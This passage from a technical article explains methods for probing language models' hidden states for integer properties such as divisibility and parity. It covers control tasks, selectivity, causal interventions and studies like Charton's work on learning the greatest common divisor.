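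| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains only 0.1 points on the real task but memorises far better. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with both high accuracy and high selectivity.

A random-label control can't distinguish a probe that memorises integer embeddings from one that doesn't. As Hewitt and Liang point out, no probe can beat chance on the random label of a word that is missing from the training data. Each integer has only one vector in the table, so every test integer is missing from the training data, and any probe, however large, scores at chance on the control. Random labels can still reveal a faulty procedure, such as one that leaks test labels into the training data.

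Control tasks are more useful for longer numbers. Llama's tokenizer ends both 371250 and 482250 with the token 250, so a random split will often put numbers with the same last token in both the training and test sets. A probe could then memorise one remainder for each of the 1,000 possible last tokens. To check for this, one can assign each last token a random digit and train the same probe to predict that digit. If the probe predicts the random digits as well as it predicts n mod 10, its score on n mod 10 may show only that the hidden state identifies the last token.

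### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues argue against penalising a probe for memorising, because knowing a language includes having memorised many words, and selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, since a weak one underestimates the information in the representation. As a control, they compare the representation with a simpler one of the same input. In this comparison, BERT's vectors contained more information about parts of speech than plain FastText vectors in only five of eleven languages.

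For integers, following Pimentel and colleagues' first recommendation means using a lookup table, since the most accurate probe for any property decodes the integer and looks the property up in a table. Their second recommendation is more useful, because the written digits and the frequency of each integer are natural simple representations to compare with. They also concede that simple probes may reveal how easily later layers can use information, and they call for a precise definition of ease of extraction.

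*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides refit the probe after each block and use it to predict the next. If the probe gave a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. Without the vectors, sending the labels for "divisible by 3" on 0 to 999 takes about 919 bits. If the vectors contain a clean feature for divisibility by 3, the probe needs only a few examples to learn it, and the total is much lower. Memorising labels doesn't reduce the total, because each label must be sent before the probe can learn from it.

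*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe itself. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task, even though other tests suggested that the method learned little by itself. A probe that could learn random labels by itself should do so from any representation, so if it succeeds with only some, those representations must be contributing, for instance by making each word easy to identify.

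### Better rivals for the probe to beat

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use controls that test a specific alternative explanation. *PRISM* (2026) re-examined a probe that had reached 95.1% accuracy in detecting whether a language model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. A classifier that only counted the words in the same sentences reached 96.5%, with "test" and "hypothetical" among its strongest clues. The released code also put 194 of the 685 positive test examples in the training data word for word, although removing such overlaps barely changed the word-counting score. The equivalent control for integers is a classifier that uses only the digits.

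*Excess Separability* (2026) requires both random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences as controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise compares its probes with shuffled labels and with short strings of characters from the text.

Random labels can also preserve the structure a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied hidden states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where success depends partly on position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position.

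Both ideas apply to integers. For divisibility by 4, one could pick 25 of the 100 two-digit endings at random and label an integer "yes" if it has one of them. If the probe does as well on these labels as on the real ones, the vectors encode two-digit endings in general rather than divisibility by 4 in particular. For primality, one could shuffle the labels only among integers with the same last digit. The shuffled labels would still reflect that nearly all primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a higher score on the real labels would have to come from something other than the last digit.

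For hidden states, Méloux and colleagues recommend running the probe on the same network with random weights. They found that a probe on a random BERT could classify the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, presumably because even random layers pass on information about which words a review contains. A random network that reads one digit at a time would also pass on the last digit, so a probe might read n mod 10 from it even though the network was never trained.

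The form of the probe can also cause errors that look like gaps in the model's knowledge. When Štefánik and colleagues applied their probe to weekdays and months, it always failed on Monday and January, and after they reversed the lists, it failed on Sunday and December. The probe evidently fails on whichever item has the value 0. They also found that probes fitted on bare arithmetic problems transferred badly to ordinary text, while probes fitted on ordinary text worked on both.

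### Testing "divisible by 3" step by step

Suppose we want to know whether a linear probe can read divisibility by 3 from Llama-3-8B's vectors for the integers 0 to 999, of which 334 are multiples of 3. Each of the following steps rules out an alternative explanation.

1. **Test on random folds and on a new range.** Random folds rule out memorised labels for single integers. Fitting on 0 to 699 and testing on 700 to 999 also rules out a pattern that only fills gaps between close neighbours. A failure on the new range is harder to interpret, because vectors of larger integers may differ in other ways.

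2. **Compute the majority baseline.** Always answering "no" is right for 66.6% of all the integers and 66.7% of the new range. This removes unequal class sizes as an explanation. In *ChronoLens* (2026), for example, a probe for types of speech act scored 95 to 97%, but the commonest type made up 84 to 96% of the test data.

3. **Fit a classifier to frequency and size alone.** This tests whether multiples of 3 stand out because people write numbers such as 12, 24 and 60 so often. Fu and colleagues found that raw frequencies gave chance scores for every remainder they tested. For primes in OEIS, by contrast, frequency is a serious rival.

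4. **Fit the same probe to the digits alone.** The input has 30 components, one for each digit in each position. As with n mod 3 above, separate digits leave a linear probe close to the majority baseline, so a clearly higher score from the embeddings must come from something else. For evenness, this baseline would score 100%.

5. **Repeat everything with random labels.** One picks 334 integers at random, calls them "multiples", and reruns the full procedure, including the choice of penalty, 200 times. This removes luck and mistakes in the procedure. If no random run matches the real score, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%.

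6. **Shuffle the vectors among the integers.** With random folds this is the same test as step 5, because either way each label meets an arbitrary vector. With the new range it mixes vectors of small and large integers. Comparing the result with labels shuffled only within each range shows how much the difference between the ranges affects the score.

7. **Use several seeds.** Repeating the folds rules out a lucky split, and training the model again rules out an accident of one training run. Fu and colleagues averaged each probe score over three seeds with ten folds each. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran its control labels with ten shuffles across three separately trained models.

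In step 5, comparing kappas is safer than comparing accuracies, which can make a useless probe look selective. A probe that fits random labels perfectly will label about a third of the test integers "yes", more or less at random, and be right 55.5% of the time. A probe that always predicts "no" is right 66.6% of the time, so its selectivity would be 11 points, even though both probes have a kappa of about 0.

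Fu and colleagues obtained a kappa of 99.8% for n mod 3 in Llama-3-8B using random folds, so it remains open whether a probe fitted on smaller integers would work on larger ones.

Control tasks help decide whether to trust a positive result, but a score near the baseline needs a separate check. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) works out how strong a signal must be before a null result is informative. For integers, one can add a known signal by moving the vectors of all multiples of 3 a small distance in one fixed direction, then increasing the distance until the probe detects the shift. If the probe misses even a large shift, 1,000 integers are too few, and its failure on the original vectors is not evidence that they lack the property.

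## Whether a model uses the property that a probe finds

A probe can pass every control and still detect information that the model never uses. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that when Llama 2 7B processes an addition problem, a probe can estimate the first number from the hidden state of any later token. In Mistral 7B, they replaced hidden states with those from a copy of the problem whose first number was 9999. In the early layers, replacing the states at the number's own tokens changed the answer greatly, but replacing those at the surrounding words had almost no effect.

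### Why probe scores and use can differ

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied the same problem in a task that includes remainders. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For example, 100 is 202 in base 7, so for N = 100 and B = 7 the answer is 2 when D = 0 and 0 when D = 1. When D = 0, the task is to find N mod B. The three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of N and B.

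One way to evaluate the formula is to compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Linear regressions on the hidden states at the token for D recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. These results are consistent with the network computing the quotient there and passing it on to the positions that produce the answer, but they don't establish that it does.

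To check this, Darade and Thorat ran the network on a second prompt, the donor, and used its values to replace only what the output positions read from the token for D. The quotient depends on all three inputs, so if the output relied on the quotient, a donor with a different N or B should have changed the answer.

| Donor differs only in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
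| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore take only D from this token, and N and B reach them by other routes. Darade and Thorat did not analyse the output positions, so the network might still compute the quotient there. They found that a probe could decode the quotient fairly well even before training, so being able to decode it is poor evidence that the network learned to compute it.

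A model may have a property that a linear probe fails to find, because later layers contain nonlinear steps and can use information that no weighted sum can extract. For instance, a linear probe fails to recover evenness from the circle for n mod 10, but a small network with one hidden layer could recover it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that, on three-digit arithmetic, linear probes did poorly at recovering the model's output from its hidden states, while other probes recovered it accurately in the deeper layers. A model may also compute a remainder only when a prompt requires it, in which case a probe on the embedding table would find nothing.

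### Changing or removing a direction

According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), if reducing a hidden state's information about a property makes the model worse at a task, this is evidence that the model uses the property; if moving the state towards the correct label makes the model better, the state probably misrepresented the input. Kadlčík and colleagues used this second test when they repaired the vectors of four integers.

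For a linear probe with weights w and offset b, the smallest change to e(n) that gives the probe a chosen output t is

Δ = (t − w · e(n) − b) · w / |w|²

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a smallest-change patch like this to test whether a model relies on the property that a probe finds. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = 0 and e(12) = (1, 0.5). The probe's output, w · e(12) + b, is 5, so it classifies 12 as even. Adding Δ = (−1.2, −1.6) to e(12) gives (−0.2, −1.1), which changes the output to −5, so the probe now classifies 12 as odd.

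Ablation removes the direction instead. Let d be w divided by its length and μ the average vector. The ablated vector is

e(n) − ((e(n) − μ) · d) d

If μ is zero, this turns (1, 0.5) into (0.4, −0.3), and the probe's output becomes 0. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies the same formula to the direction that distinguishes one human language from another. As a control for its steering experiments, it also moves the hidden states equally far in random directions, because any large change might disrupt a model.

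Ablation results can mislead. Ablation may have no effect because the model has the same information in other directions, or it may do harm because the new vector is unlike any that occurred in training. Inserting a state from a real run on another prompt, as Darade and Thorat did, makes the second problem less likely.

### Interventions on numbers in language models

Zhu and colleagues moved Mistral 7B's hidden states along the direction their probe used to estimate the size of the answer. Changing layers 14 to 19 made the answer larger, by any amount, 73% of the time, far more often than lengthening the hidden state along its own direction did. The experiment did not change any remainder separately from size.

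They also replaced the hidden state of one digit at a time. In 5678 + 1234, replacing the state for the 8 with that of a 9 changed the answer from 6912 to 6913. This changes whether the number is even, but only by replacing the whole digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested periodic patterns directly. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the hidden state for the number a as a weighted combination of nine functions:

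a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With one period, this describes a helix, which goes around a circle while moving steadily along a line. To test the fit, they ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's hidden state with the fitted state for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The table gives the results for GPT-J at the layer where each replacement worked best.

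| Replacement | Rise for a + b | Rise for a mod 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real hidden state | 8.34 | 0.98 |
| Fitted helix | 7.21 | 1.11 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 1.00 |
| Fitted polynomial | 3.09 | 0.88 |

For addition, the helix restores most of the effect of the real hidden state and clearly outperforms the alternatives. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not, and removing the helix from the hidden state hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses these patterns to add. But each replacement changes the entire number, including its size and all four periods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of n mod 2, n mod 5 or n mod 10.

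The results for a mod 2 are weaker evidence about evenness than they seem. The polynomial has degree nine, so no weighted sum of its components can alternate between even and odd numbers all the way from 0 to 99. Yet it does nearly as well as the real state. This may be because the measure includes only the right answer's score, so a replacement that raised the scores of both "0" and "1" would also appear to work.

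Levy and Geva came closest to changing a remainder. In Llama 3 8B, they reversed the hidden state along the two directions of their circular probe for one digit, which moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle, five places away. They then had the model complete a trivial sum such as 373 + 0. Moving the last digit this way should change the answer to 378, which is even instead of odd but has the same remainder when divided by 5.

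The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half of the answers counted as close, for example because the changed digit was off by one. But if the original number is 373 and the intended number is 378, the answers 377 and 379 are close and still odd. Levy and Geva do not report how often the answer changed from odd to even or from even to odd.

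The exact rate may be low because the model stores evenness separately, as the wave with period 2 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's fit suggests. Reversing only the circle for the last digit could leave that wave unchanged, so the new state would contain conflicting information about whether the number is even. Reversing both the circle and the wave would test this explanation.

Other interventions are less specific. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), replacing the part of a model's state that encodes one number with the part for another made the model generate the new number about 80% of the time. This changed the number's value as a whole. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) identified neurons that matter for arithmetic and sorted them by the patterns they respond to. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that some respond to numbers with a particular remainder, and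 that ablating arithmetic neurons sharply lowers performance. But the ablated group also includes neurons that respond to ranges of values and digit patterns, so the result does not show what the remainder neurons contribute.

No published experiment seems to have changed evenness, divisibility or primality alone in a language model and measured the effect on its answers. Hwang and colleagues isolated individual primes by ablation, but in small networks whose input vectors they built with a formula.

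Increasing the size of 12 gives another integer, but no integer is like 12 in every way except that it is odd, so an experiment that changes parity would have to test the model on several tasks. If the model called the altered 12 odd but still answered 14 to 12 + 2, the direction would matter for questions about evenness but not for addition. A researcher could also move 13 to the "composite" side of a primality probe and ask the model to factor it.

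*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of which number a model picks when any number in a range is acceptable, points out that even a successful intervention finds a place where one can control the model but doesn't show how much of the model's normal behaviour depends on that place.

### Divisibility tests revealed by a model's answers

Sometimes a model's answers are enough to show which properties it uses. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers between 1 and a million, written as digits in a chosen base. In base 10, the best model was right for 84.7% of random pairs. But when Charton tested each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 separately, the model could handle only 13 of them: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. Apart from 1, these are all products of 2s and 5s,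 the prime factors of 10.

The accuracy is high because small divisors are so common. The share of random pairs with greatest common divisor k is about

6 / (π²k²)

The share of random integer pairs whose greatest common divisor is k is 61% for k = 1 and 15% for k = 2, but only 0.006% for k = 100. The shares for the 13 divisors that the model predicts correctly add up to 84.3%, almost exactly the accuracy that Charton measured.

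The model's mistakes are just as regular. For nearly all pairs with the same greatest common divisor, it gives the same answer:

| True greatest common divisor | Answer in base 10 | Answer in base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 10 | 2 |
| 32 | 16 | 32 |

Each answer is the largest divisor of the true result that the model can handle, so the answers show which divisibility tests affect the output. The base-10 model answers 5 when the true result is 5, 15 or 35, so it uses divisibility by 5 but not by 3 or 7. The base-2 model doesn't use divisibility by 5 either. Charton's explanation is that the models use the last digits, which determine divisibility only by products of the base's prime factors. In base 11, the best model handled 2 of the 100 divisors, while in base 420, which is 2² × 3 × 5 × 7, it handled 38.

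If a hidden layer encoded divisibility by 3 but the information never reached the output, Charton's test would miss it, though a probe might find it.

Accuracy alone can also hide what a model has learned. In one experiment, Charton made every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 equally common in training. The accuracy of a base-10 model on random pairs then fell from 81% to 6% within one epoch (300,000 training examples). The model still used the same divisibility tests to group the pairs, but it changed the answer it gave for each group. It had been answering 1 whenever the greatest common divisor was 1, 3, 7 or 9, and it switched to a mixture of 11 and 19 for all of these pairs, then to 73.

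With suitable training, the models learned more primes. A model in base 1000 made no visible progress for about 100 epochs, then learned to detect divisibility by 3 in about five more. When Charton trained models on a mix with many more small numbers, the base-10 model got 48 of the 100 divisors right, learning 3 by epoch 25, 7 by epoch 220 and 11 by epoch 750. No fixed number of final digits determines divisibility by these primes, so the model must have learned to use more of the number. When Charton also made large divisors more common, the best models, all in bases of 1000 or more, got 91 right and missed only the nine primes from 59 to 97.

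Charton's code, released as *Int2Int* (2025), uses the greatest common divisor as its first worked example. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) extends the approach to the Collatz sequence, in which an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number n by 3n + 1. The models predicted later terms almost perfectly for large classes of inputs, but they did not learn a general algorithm. Their errors also often followed predictable formulas.

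### When a probe beats the model's own answers

A model can also answer badly even when a probe finds the answer in its hidden states. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and fitted a linear classifier to the hidden state at the end of the question. Then they fine-tuned the models on such questions, with and without adding the classifier's loss to the training objective. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 50.

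| Model | Original answers | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
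| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The gap between the first two columns is large partly because the comparison favours the probe. The probe learned from many labelled examples, while each model saw only one worked example in its prompt. Mistral and Llama 2 almost always gave the second number, whatever the numbers were. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the errors. Much of the gap therefore came from how the models responded to this kind of prompt.

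The probe may also compute the property itself. If a hidden state encodes the logarithms of two numbers, a linear probe can compare them by subtracting one from the other, even if the model never does. Yuchi and colleagues checked this indirectly by estimating each number's size with a separate probe and comparing the estimates. In four of the seven models, a classifier trained to compare the numbers directly was much more accurate than this method, which suggests that those models do compare the numbers internally. The evidence is weaker for the other three.

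Adding the probe's loss during training raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%. Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers, but the extra loss also gives the model more training on which number is larger. They acknowledge that they did not change the representations while the model was answering, so the experiment doesn't show how the model uses them.

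All these questions concern size, not divisibility. To run the same comparison for divisibility, one could ask Llama-3-8B for remainders on division by 3. Its vectors encode n mod 3 almost perfectly, but the model might still answer badly.

### Readable remainders and learning to add

Fu and colleagues tested whether a model with readable remainders learns arithmetic faster. They fine-tuned two Transformers on addition, one trained on the original web text and the other the Unigram Replace version, whose training text contained random numbers and whose vectors have no readable remainders. The model trained on the original text learned much faster, both with numbers of up to six digits and with numbers of up to nine.

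This is only a correlation, because the two models differ in far more than their remainders. Random replacement destroyed every link between a number and its context, so the model trained on the original text could also have learned which numbers are larger, which tend to follow each other, and perhaps some sums that appeared on web pages, any of which could help it learn addition.

The Transformers from Fu and colleagues' other altered training runs would allow a better comparison, since their kappas for n mod 10 range from 28.8% to 77.2%. If models with higher kappas learned steadily faster, remainders would be a more plausible cause, although the altered texts also differ in other ways. A more direct test would remove the remainder directions from the original model's embedding table before fine-tuning it on addition, and remove the same number of random directions from a copy. If the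 model without remainder directions learned more slowly than the copy, this would be evidence that readable remainders help. The difference might be small or brief, because fine-tuning could restore the missing directions.
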